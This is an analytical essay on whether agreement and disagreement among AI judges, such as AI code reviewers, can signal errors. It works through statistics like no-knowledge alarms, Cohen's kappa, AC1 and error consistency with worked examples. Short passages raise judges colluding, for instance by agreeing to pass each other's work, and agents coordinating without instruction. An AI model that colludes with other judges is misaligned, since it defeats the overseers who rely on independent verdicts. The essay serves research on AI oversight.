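# Agreement and disagreement among AI agents as an oversight signal, and the statistics that can mislead it

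## What comparing the verdicts of AI agents can and cannot show

Companies and researchers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other AI models. A model that does this, called a judge, gives a verdict on a piece of work or a claim, such as whether a code change contains a bug. The correct verdict, or ground truth, is usually unknown at the time of checking, but an overseer with several judges can still compare their verdicts. Some overseers treat disagreement as a sign of error and agreement as a sign that the work is right. Others worry that the judges may be coordinating if they agree suspiciously often.

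### Why overseers compare judges at all

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives two reasons why ground truth may be missing. Overseers may be able to check the work but lack the time or money. Or they may not know enough to check it, either because the models are more capable than they are or because they do not understand the task.

Software development is already short of review capacity. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, an announcement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the company's code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and review became a bottleneck. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck. 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those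 same agents wrote. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Judges, by contrast, are cheap. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), the average review cost between $0.002 and $0.12, depending on the Claude 5.5 model and its effort setting. With the strongest model at medium effort, having two judges review 1,000 changes would cost about $190. Anthropic's own product, which sends a team of agents to each change, costs $15–25 per review and still leaves approval to a human.

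Human review costs more than review by AI agents, and this affects what people get to see. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) describes systems in which a costly human assessor looks only at the items that cheap agents pass on. If every agent makes the same mistake about an item, the item may never reach the person who could correct it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) relies on agreement even more heavily. It argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, and it addresses the risk of missed defects by running several independent agents and requiring them to agree before sign-off.

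### Why two judges agree or disagree

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict, and the disagreement rate is one minus the agreement rate. Two judges may agree for at least four reasons.

The most welcome is that both are right. They may also agree by chance, and when most items are sound, chance produces a lot of agreement: two judges that each flagged a random 12.5% of items would give the same verdict on 78% of them. (Kappa is a measure that corrects for this.)

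Shared bias is harder to dismiss. Agents with similar training or design can err in the same direction without any coordination. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists a memorised heuristic and a preference for answers in a certain position among the possible causes. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers to a medical question often all matched, and between 13% and 22% of those unanimous answers were incorrect, depending on the benchmark. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) equates a nine-judge panel to two effective votes. Judges that can see each other's verdicts are also subject to what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls conformity bias, in which each agent moves toward the apparent majority even when the majority is mistaken.

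The remaining reason is collusion, in which agents coordinate their verdicts or actions toward an end their overseer did not approve. For example, two judges might agree to pass each other's work. Gradient Institute's explainer *Scaling Sameness* is mostly about shared bias, but the institute has also described agents inside frontier labs that found each other and began working together without explicit instruction. This is evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to, but not that judges have colluded on their verdicts.

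Disagreement has fewer possible causes than agreement. If an item has one correct verdict and two judges differ on it, at least one is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel bases an alarm on this fact but acknowledges that a test may have no ground truth.

Some items are ambiguous in this way. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people who had labelled the same texts. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' agreement with a held-out human averaged about 0.89 where two other people agreed and 0.66 where those two disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided people. Code can be ambiguous too. Shen and colleagues counted 55 of their 90 patches as wrong, but for 32 of those 55, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Two careful reviewers could disagree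 about such a patch.

Random variation is the other cause, since the same model run twice on the same item can give different verdicts. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning a judge unchanged altered 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts, while the total score moved by about a point. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a strong judge gave the same verdict in all eight runs on 91.1% of 774 cases. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews and saw no verdict change, but that sample is too small to rule out a flip rate of up to about 16%.

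In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people and AI judges scored answers to riddles. The people disagreed about whether an answer was correct 8.4 times as often when two AI judges disagreed about it as when the judges agreed, so disagreement between the judges did help identify hard cases. But the judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, and comparing their verdicts could not reveal those.

### Two judges and 1,000 code changes

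Suppose a team has 1,000 code changes to review and 100 of them are flawed. The prevalence (the share of items that are truly flawed) is 10%. Each of two judges misses 20% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The overseer sees only the judges' verdicts.

How often the judges fail together depends on how their errors are related. The simplest assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the ground truth of an item is known, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. Conditional independence allows two competent judges to agree often because both respond to the same bugs. It excludes any further connection, such as a type of bug that both tend to overlook.

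Under this assumption the probabilities multiply. Both judges accept a flawed change with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected number they both accept is 4 of the 100. They disagree on an expected 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 32 flawed changes and both flag the other 64. Of the 900 sound changes, they disagree on an expected 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 900 = 85.5. The expected totals are therefore 32 + 85.5 = 117.5 disagreements and 882.5 agreements, an agreement rate of 88.25%.

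The error correlation, or phi, is the correlation between two judges' error indicators, each of which is 1 when that judge is wrong and 0 when it is right. It is positive when the judges err on the same items more often than independence predicts. In *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026), two automatic evaluators judged 720 replies. Both were right on 484, only the first was right on 39, only the second was right on 170, and both were wrong on 27. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about 18. Phi is (484 × 27 − 39 × 170) / √(523 × 197 × 654 × 66) ≈ 0.097, a weak positive correlation. The numbers under the square root are how many replies each evaluator got right and wrong.

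Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same quantity to calculate false agreement, the event that two judges both accept something false or flawed. If the judges' miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation of their errors on flawed items is ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With both miss rates at 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the rate at which both judges miss a flaw is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so they now accept the same 12 flawed changes. Each judge still misses 20 in total, 8 of them alone, so the two disagree on 16 flawed changes instead of 32, while the results for sound changes stay the same.

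| Expected number of changes | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 on flawed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, both accept | 4 | 12 |
| Flawed, judges disagree | 32 | 16 |
| Flawed, both flag | 64 | 72 |
| Sound, both accept | 812.25 | 812.25 |
| Sound, judges disagree | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Sound, both flag | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Agreement rate | 88.25% | 89.85% |

Shared misses have tripled, but the agreement rate has risen by only 1.6 percentage points, because most of the disagreement comes from false alarms on the 900 sound changes, which the correlation does not affect. Even if the judges missed the same 20 flawed changes, the rate would reach only 91.45%. With 1,000 changes, sampling error alone moves an agreement rate by about one point in either direction, so an overseer could easily mistake the rise for noise.

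Correlated errors can look like good news. Suppose that a team merges every change both judges accept and sends every disagreement to a human. If the judges' errors are correlated, the human has about 16 fewer disputes to settle than if they were independent, but 12 bugs ship instead of 4. Two better judges with independent errors could produce the same number of flags and disagreements. If each missed about 14.9% of flawed changes and wrongly flagged about 4.4% of sound ones, the overseer would see the same counts, but only about 2 bugs would get past both judges. The additional misses also look the same whether they come from shared bias or from collusion.

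In this example, acceptance by both judges still makes a change less likely to be flawed. The chance of a flaw is 10% before any review. After both judges accept the change, it falls to 0.5% if their errors are independent and 1.5% in the correlated case, but the overseer cannot tell which figure applies.

The correlation of 0.5 covers only the flawed changes. Over all 1,000 changes, the same errors have a correlation of about 0.16. Even under conditional independence, that figure would be 0.03 rather than zero, because flawed changes are harder for both judges. A published error correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which items it covers.

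The assumed judges are rather good. In tests by Shen and colleagues, Claude 5.5 reviewers accepted 45–78% of wrong patches and rejected 6–20% of correct ones, though the wrong patches were hard cases that had already passed a benchmark's tests. The best agent tested in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) caught 71.9% of known bugs in open-source projects, while the best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) caught only about a third of known defects. The assumed 5% rate of false flags is also slightly low, since six AI reviewers in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) rejected 8.8% of correct programs on average. Higher miss rates let more flawed changes past both judges even when their errors are independent. Two independent judges that each missed 47% of flawed changes, the rate for the strongest Claude 5.5 model at medium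 effort, would both accept 22 of the 100.

### Four views of the same votes

Corrada-Emmanuel argues that disagreement among AI agents is a usable warning of error. When a correct verdict exists, disagreement proves that at least one agent is wrong, even without an answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel concedes that agreement never proves the agents are correct.

Gradient Institute advises overseers to treat unanimity itself as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or novel situations, where honest and independent judges should sometimes disagree.

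A third approach, from statistics, is to model the votes. The 1979 Dawid-Skene model estimates the ground truth and each judge's error rates from the votes alone. It assumes conditional independence, which does not hold in the right-hand column of the table.

The most sceptical view is that votes alone cannot reveal errors that judges share. Gorbett and colleagues, and Chang and Zhang, argue for versions of this view. So does *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which concludes that judges' scores cannot identify a common error without further assumptions or an external anchor. An external anchor is evidence about correctness from outside the panel, such as human labels or an executable test.

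These views overlap more than they first appear to, and much of the dispute is about four questions. How strongly do the errors of real models correlate? Can an overseer detect that correlation without an answer key? If agreement is higher than it should be, can anyone tell whether the cause is collusion or shared bias? How much does evidence from outside the votes add, given that overseers compare judges because such evidence is expensive?

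## The case for disagreement as an alarm that needs no answer key

When two judges give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. An overseer can know this without understanding the question or trusting either judge, even if both judges are more capable than the overseer.

Disagreements also set a minimum for the number of errors, because when only two verdicts are possible, each disagreement contains exactly one wrong verdict. The two code reviewers with independent errors disagree on an expected 117.5 of the 1,000 changes, so together they give at least 117.5 wrong verdicts. The true total is 130, because each reviewer misses 20 flaws and wrongly flags 45 sound changes. The other 12.5 wrong verdicts come from the 6.25 changes that both reviewers get wrong. Disagreements therefore account for 90% of the wrong verdicts. That share falls to 78%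 if the reviewers' errors on flawed changes have a correlation of 0.5.

If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂ and disagree on a share d of the items, then d ≤ e₁ + e₂. For example, two judges that disagree on 20% of items cannot both be more than 90% accurate.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, apply the same inequality to programs, where disagreement is easy to observe by running them. They had 16 language models each write 10 programs per task for two benchmarks of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. Among tasks where a model made any errors, its programs gave different outputs on 66% in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP. Disagreement produces no false positives as long as each task has a single correct behaviour.

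Comparing more programs per task caught more errors. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks and 50 programs exposed 81%. When all the programs behaved alike, the error rate on MBPP still averaged 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks, so agreement was only weak evidence that the programs were correct. The tasks were also small exercises with precise instructions. Instructions for larger programs usually leave more behaviour unspecified, so a difference in output may not be an error.

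### The no-knowledge alarm

An overseer who counts disagreements learns that there are errors, but may really want to know whether the judges are good enough to use. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, built an alarm that answers this for judges choosing between two verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, covers three or more. The alarm's only inputs are how often each judge gave each verdict and how accurate the overseer needs the judges to be. For code review it works like this:

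1. The overseer sets a requirement, for example that each judge must be right on more than half of the sound changes and more than half of the flawed ones. (An overall figure would be too lenient, since a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate when 90% of changes are sound.)
2. The overseer assumes some number of sound changes.
3. For each judge, the overseer lists every score that is consistent with that number and with the judge's totals.
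4. The overseer checks whether those scores allow all the judges to meet the requirement, then repeats the exercise for every other possible number of sound changes.
5. If no number allows it, the alarm sounds. One of the numbers must be the true one, so at least one judge has fallen short.

Suppose two judges review 10 changes. Judge 1 passes 9 and flags 1, while judge 2 passes 2 and flags 8. Assume first that 6 changes are sound and 4 are flawed. If the change judge 1 flags is sound, judge 1 is right on 5 of the 6 sound changes and none of the flawed ones. If that change is flawed, judge 1 is right on all 6 sound changes but only 1 of the 4 flawed ones. It fails the requirement in both cases. Judge 2 passes only 2 changes, so it is right on at most 2 of the 6 sound ones and fails too.

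The other possible numbers lead to the same conclusion:

| Assumed number of sound changes | Judge 1's best score on flawed changes | Judge 2's best score on sound changes | Which judge must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Between 1 of 10 and 1 of 7 | More than half, where there are any | Judge 1 |
| 4 to 8 | Between 1 of 6 and 1 of 2 | Between 2 of 4 and 2 of 8 | Both |
| 9 or 10 | 1 of 1, where there are any | 2 of 9 or 2 of 10 | Judge 2 |

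No row has both judges meeting the requirement, so the alarm sounds. But which judge fails changes from row to row, which is why Corrada-Emmanuel says that the alarm cannot identify the judge at fault. The overseer would need other information to do that, such as a good reason to believe that at least 9 of the 10 changes are sound, in which case Judge 2 would be the one that failed.

The judges in this example set off the alarm only because they differ so much. With two labels and a requirement of more than half right on each label, the alarm sounds only if the numbers of items the judges pass differ by roughly half the test or more. The two reviewers of 1,000 changes would never set it off, because each is expected to flag 125, and two perfect judges would also flag 125 each if exactly 125 changes were flawed.

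Corrada-Emmanuel also describes a stronger version that compares verdicts item by item, so judges with identical totals can trigger the alarm if they flagged different items. For the two code reviewers with independent errors, the item-by-item counts show that they cannot both be more than about 94% right on each label. This is correct but not very helpful, because both reviewers miss 20% of the flaws, and an overseer who required 90% on each label would get no alarm even though both fail.

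Knowing the prevalence would help a lot, and Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues suggest using such side information where it exists. If the overseer knew that exactly 100 changes were flawed, they could infer from the same votes that the judges cannot both catch more than about 83% of them, which is close to the true 80%. With a correlation of 0.5 on flawed changes, the limit would be about 87%, so correlated errors make the alarm less sensitive even when the prevalence is known.

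### The 25 MT-Bench comparisons

Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the alarm on 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader sees answers from two models and either picks the better one or declares a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. The panel chose model A 5 times and model B 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4 chose A 4 times and B 18 times, and declared 3 ties.

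The alarm has to check all 351 ways to divide 25 items among three labels. Suppose the correct answers were 8 As, 9 Bs and 8 ties. GPT-4 declared only 3 ties, so it could be right on at most 3 of the 8 and would fail a 50% requirement. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that checking all 351 possibilities shows that any requirement above about 46% would trigger the alarm.

That figure appears to be wrong. Suppose instead that the correct answers were 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties. The panel could then have been right on 5 of the As, 10 of the Bs and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 on 4 of the As, all 15 Bs and 3 of the ties. Both would have scored at least two-thirds on every label, so a 50% requirement would not set off the alarm. The requirement would have to be above two-thirds to do so.

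The error makes the demonstration less impressive but doesn't affect the logic of the method. Corrada-Emmanuel puts GPT-4's accuracy at about 14% on the comparisons that human experts considered ties. An alarm with a 50% accuracy requirement would have missed this failure. The alarm assumes that the correct answers are whichever ones are most favorable to the judges, so it avoids false positives but misses many failures.

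### Measuring how strongly models disagree

The alarm treats every disagreement alike, but an answer may be slightly unlikely or almost impossible according to a second model's probabilities. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses this difference in degree to predict which answers are wrong. One model, the generator, writes an answer, and a second, the verifier, processes the question and answer once without generating text. The verifier's probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word) are used to calculate two scores.

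The first is cross-model perplexity. If the answer has T tokens and the verifier gives token t a probability pₜ, based on the question and the tokens before it, the score is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ).

A score of 1 means the verifier was certain of every token, and a score of 10 means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave them was one in ten. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, gives "1942" a low probability, which raises the score and marks the answer as suspect.

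The second score, cross-model entropy, measures how uncertain the verifier is at each position, regardless of which token the generator wrote. The entropy at each position is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. The final score is the average over all positions in the answer.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU), trivia questions with and without a supporting text (TriviaQA), and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. The table shows averages over the pairs in which the verifier was more than five percentage points more accurate than the generator.

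| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Verifier gives a different answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Cross-model perplexity is most useful on MMLU, where the generator is often confidently wrong and its own uncertainty is little help in detecting errors. On trivia without a supporting text, the generator's own entropy does slightly better than either cross-model score. Both cross-model scores are weak on arithmetic.

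The last row best supports the simple version of the argument. In this method, the verifier answers the question itself, and the signal is whether its answer differs from the original. This beat the other three signals on every dataset, though it takes more computation because the verifier has to write an answer. The advantage is large on arithmetic, probably because two models that make different mistakes seldom reach the same wrong number. Judges that can only pass or flag an item don't have this advantage, since two wrong verdicts on the same item are always identical.

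Cross-model perplexity can also fail badly. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a supporting text, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847. Qwen was only one percentage point more accurate than Mistral on these questions. The score can penalise a correct answer merely because the verifier would have worded it differently. Gorbett and Jana did not test verifiers that were less accurate than the generator, and none of their models had more than about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models now used as judges.

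### Sending disagreements to a human

The most practical use of disagreement is to decide what a human should look at. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced a method called query by committee in 1992. It trains several models on the same labelled examples, then requests a label for an example on which they disagree, with the aim of training better models with fewer labels. An overseer of AI judges can use the same rule when people can't review every case.

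If the team that sends its judges' disagreements to a human also rejects every change both judges flag, and the judges' errors are independent, the human reads about 118 changes and 4 flaws get through. With only one judge, the human would read all 125 flagged changes and 20 flaws would still get through. The second judge therefore stops 16 more flaws without adding to the human's work, although the team also rejects about 2 sound changes that nobody has read.

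Only 32 of the 117.5 disagreements, or 27%, concern flawed changes. In the rest, one judge has wrongly flagged sound code. A developer who finds nothing wrong after about three in four alarms may start to ignore them.

Defenders of the alarm can reply that it detects errors by judges, including false flags. Checking disagreements is also a better use of the human's time than random checks, since 118 changes picked at random would contain about 12 flaws instead of 32. I think this is a good answer for ordinary bugs, but it gets worse as flaws become rarer. With the same judges, about 3% of disagreements would concern flawed changes if 1% of changes were flawed, and about one in 300 would if only one change in 1,000 were flawed. Correlated errors also reduce this share. With a correlation of 0.5 on flawed changes and the original prevalence of 10%, it falls from 27% to 16%.

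The human workload depends on the task and the number of judges. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, nine AI judgments were unanimous on 85.79% of 39,698 yes-or-no decisions. Sending every split decision to a human would therefore mean reviewing about 5,600. Humans would not settle all of these reliably, since two human reviewers who checked a sample of 852 decisions agreed on only 89.6%.

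Agents disagree far more on contested subjects. In *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, Wawer and Chudziak looked for comments that people disagree about, rather than errors. They gave 600 social media comments to five agents built on the same model, with instructions to emphasise different values such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The agents split on 446 of them (74%). Escalation based on the amount of disagreement found 92% of the contested comments, but its F1 score, which combines the share found with the share of escalations that were justified, was only 0.50. Sending all 600 to a human would have scored the same if "contested" means the third of the comments that people disagreed about most.

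Their more elaborate rule, which also compared the agents' reasoning, reached an F1 of 0.55. They expected people to be most divided over comments on which the agents reasoned alike but reached different verdicts. People were slightly more divided over these comments than over those on which the agents' reasoning also differed, but the gap was not statistically significant. Whether the agents reached different verdicts mattered much more than whether their reasoning also differed.

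### When one judge is known to be better

Disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, but an overseer may have other reasons to trust one of them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning. On JudgeBench, which asks judges to pick the better of two answers to difficult questions, the two disagreed on 69 of 350 pairs. A person who could not see the judges' verdicts or the benchmark's labels agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of these and with JEV on 1, and could not decide the other 11. Adopting GPT-6's verdicts would have resolved nearly all the decidable disputes as the person did, without human review.

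An overseer in this position may not need to wait for a disagreement. Li and colleagues accept JEV's verdict when it is confident and call GPT-6 only when it is not. On 1,610 held-out pairs, this rule called GPT-6 for 31% and scored 93.4%, at 41% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which scored 92.5%. Escalating on disagreement would have required both judges to review every pair. However, the confidence rule misses confident mistakes, which JEV made more often when the worse answer was more elaborately written.

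Choosing between judges of similar ability is harder. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark where JEV and GPT-6 had equal scores, the person sided with GPT-6 on 17 of 29 disputes and with JEV on 5, and could not decide the other 7. Always trusting GPT-6 would have been wrong on 5 of the 22 disputes the person could decide. A third judge could settle such disputes by majority vote, but that requires assumptions about the judges' errors that the logical argument does not need.

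### When the rules are unclear

Disagreement proves that at least one agent is wrong only when the question has a single acceptable answer, and it is not rare for a question to have more than one. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. If each comparison has a single right answer, two experts who agree at that rate cannot both be more than 90% accurate. If some comparisons have more than one, some of the disagreements may not be errors.

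O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, studied disagreements between a moderation model and humans at Reddit, where moderators apply both site-wide rules and the rules of individual communities. An AI auditor examined 6,760 of these disagreements and judged the model's decision defensible under the written rules in 80.6% of them. In some of these cases the human had applied an unwritten norm, and in others the rules could support either decision.

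The exact percentage may be unreliable because the auditor is also an AI judge. O'Herlihy and Català compared its assessments with human ratings on only 30 cases and found a correlation of 0.66. Even so, an overseer who counted all 6,760 disagreements as errors by the model would probably have been badly misled.

Clearer rules can remove part of the problem. O'Herlihy and Català had the auditor assess the same 37,286 decisions from one large community with three versions of its rules. Given only the rules' titles, the auditor rated the opposite decision as also defensible in 18.2% of cases. That share fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full text. A cluster of disagreements may therefore be a reason to rewrite the judges' instructions before replacing the judges.

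O'Herlihy and Català propose sending decisions to human moderators in communities whose rules remain unclear. In a test on past decisions, their criteria would have left 78.6% to the model. Ambiguity therefore damages escalation less than it damages the proof, because a person should often make the decisions that the rules leave open.

Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that the alarm does not show whether a judge or the answer key is at fault. An overseer can treat a doubtful answer key as one more judge and check whether it disagrees with the others. This would have helped with HaluEval, a benchmark of factual accuracy. Li and colleagues reviewed 26 items that both JEV and GPT-6 had got wrong according to the benchmark's labels, and found that the evidence did not support the label in 24 of them.

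### When the judges agree

The alarm never goes off when all the judges fail in the same way, so Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues recommend using enough judges that a few are more likely to fail than all of them at once. They compare the alarm to a smoke detector, which is worth having even though it misses some dangers and cannot identify the cause of a fire.

I think this is a fair defence of the alarm as one safeguard among several. But extra judges help only if their errors differ, and votes alone cannot establish that.

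The results for JEV and GPT-6 also suggest that disagreement works better for supervising weak judges than strong ones. By JudgeBench's labels, JEV made 75 errors, and GPT-6 gave the right verdict on 60 of those pairs. GPT-6 made 24 errors, and JEV disagreed on only 9 of them. An overseer comparing their verdicts would have been warned of 80% of the weaker judge's errors but only 38% of the stronger judge's.

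## Agreement corrected for chance: kappa and the measures built on it

The two code reviewers agree on 88.25% of the 1,000 changes when their errors are independent, but flagging the same number of changes at random would already produce about 78% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides the remainder by the most that was possible beyond chance:

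κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The observed agreement rate is pₒ and the chance rate is pₑ. Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts.

By chance, the reviewers would both flag a change with probability 0.125² and both pass it with probability 0.875², so pₑ = 0.125² + 0.875² = 0.781. With independent errors, kappa is (0.8825 − 0.7813) / 0.2188 = 0.46. If their errors on flawed changes have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 89.85% of changes and kappa is 0.54. That correlation also triples the number of flaws that both reviewers accept, even though people usually read a higher kappa as better reliability.

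Readers would not notice a problem from the usual verbal labels. On Landis and Koch's scale, reproduced in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, any kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". Landis and Koch admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary.

### What counts as chance

Several other measures use the same formula but define chance differently.

| Measure | Chance agreement | Chance rate for the reviewers | Value with independent errors |
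|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each judge flags at its own rate, but at random | 78.1% | 0.46 |
| Scott's pi | Both judges flag at their average rate, at random | 78.1% | 0.46 |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same as Scott's pi, for a panel of any size | 78.1% | 0.46 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two verdicts drawn from the pool of all verdicts, without replacement | 78.1% | 0.46 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Agreement through guessing, which AC1 assumes is rare when most verdicts are the same | 21.9% | 0.85 |

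Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ only when one judge flags more than the other. Suppose one reviewer flagged 18% of changes and the other 7%, and they still agreed on 88.25%. Scott's pi would stay at 0.46, but Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.48, because two judges with different flagging rates are less likely to agree by chance.

Fleiss' kappa averages the agreement over every pair of judges in a panel, so with two judges it equals Scott's pi. Krippendorff's alpha can also be used with missing verdicts and graded scores. On 1,000 changes, alpha differs from Scott's pi only in the fourth decimal place.

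AC1 is the real exception. It assumes that judges guess more often when they use the two possible verdicts more evenly. If they flag a share q of items on average, the estimated rate of guessing is 4q(1 − q). A guess matches another verdict half the time, so the chance rate is 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 50%.

### Two reasons for a higher kappa

Kappa has no way to separate competence from shared error. Suppose that both judges catch a share s of the flaws, wrongly flag a share f of the sound changes, and flag a share q of all changes. If the prevalence is π and their errors on flawed changes have a correlation of ρ, but their false flags are independent, then

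κ = [π(1 − π)(s − f)² + πρs(1 − s)] / [q(1 − q)].

The first term in the numerator grows as the judges get better at telling flawed changes from sound ones, and the second grows as they miss more of the same flaws. For the two reviewers, the first term is 0.0506, and a correlation of 0.5 makes the second 0.008. Dividing by the denominator, 0.1094, gives a kappa of 0.46 from the first term alone and 0.54 from both.

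An overseer who sees only the votes cannot tell which term has grown. The two better judges described earlier, whose errors are independent, also have a kappa of 0.54.

*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, a 1988 epidemiology article, treats kappa more favourably. It concludes that kappa can indicate validity as well as reliability under certain circumstances, but cautions that the errors in paired measurements may not be independent. Under the formula, a higher kappa means better judges if ρ is zero, the prevalence is known and the judges keep flagging the same number of changes. But ρ may not be zero for AI judges with similar training.

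### When flaws are rare

Now suppose that the same judges review 1,000 changes of which only 1% are flawed.

| | 10% flawed, independent errors | 10% flawed, correlation 0.5 | 1% flawed, independent errors | 1% flawed, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected flaws both accept | 4 | 12 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Agreement rate | 88.25% | 89.85% | 90.28% | 90.44% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
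| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With independent errors, the agreement rate rises by two points when flaws become rarer, while kappa falls from 0.46 to 0.10. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) describe this as one of two paradoxes in *High agreement but low Kappa*. The other is that judges with different flagging rates can have a higher kappa than judges who agree equally often but have similar rates, as in the example with 18% and 7%. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* traces that effect to the chance term, which is usually larger when two judges use the verdicts in similar proportions.

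Gwet introduced AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) as a more stable alternative to kappa. It is stable here because it gives high scores to agreement that needs no skill. Two judges that each flagged a random 12.5% of changes would have an AC1 of 0.72. If they each flagged 5.75% at random, the rate at which the reviewers flag changes when flaws are rare, their AC1 would be 0.88, almost the same as the reviewers' 0.89. Kappa would be zero in both cases. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1.

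Defenders of kappa can reply that the fall to 0.10 is no paradox, because kappa, unlike the agreement rate, measures how much the reviewers' verdicts have in common beyond their general tendency to pass changes. When 1% of changes are flawed, each reviewer flags 57.5 of the 1,000 on average, and 49.5 of those flags are false alarms. If one reviewer flags a change, the other has only a 15% chance of flagging it too. Their flags therefore have little in common, although neither reviewer has become worse at the task.

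This defends the arithmetic well, but an overseer may still be asking the wrong question. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* argues that doctors want to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis, and recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings. For the reviewers, agreement on flags falls from 53% to 15% as flaws become rarer, while agreement on passes rises from 93% to 95%. Reporting both shows where the disagreement lies. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis*, an early article on the problem, also advises against reporting kappa alone.

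None of these measures shows how often both reviewers miss the same flaw. When 1% of items are flawed, a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers' misses triples the expected number of flaws that both accept, but it raises kappa by less than 0.02 and AC1 by less than 0.01.

### Error consistency

Kappa counts it as agreement beyond chance when two judges both recognise the same bug. To measure shared mistakes, one has to remove the agreement that comes from being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this with a measure called error consistency. They replaced each verdict with a record of whether it was right or wrong, then applied Cohen's formula to those records:

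k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two judges' accuracies, and c_obs is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. The reviewers are each 93.5% accurate, so c_exp is 0.878. Error consistency is 0.03 when their errors are independent and 0.16 when they are correlated. These values equal the error correlations over all 1,000 changes because the two measures coincide when judges are equally accurate. The relative increase in error consistency is far larger than that in kappa, which rises from 0.46 to 0.54.

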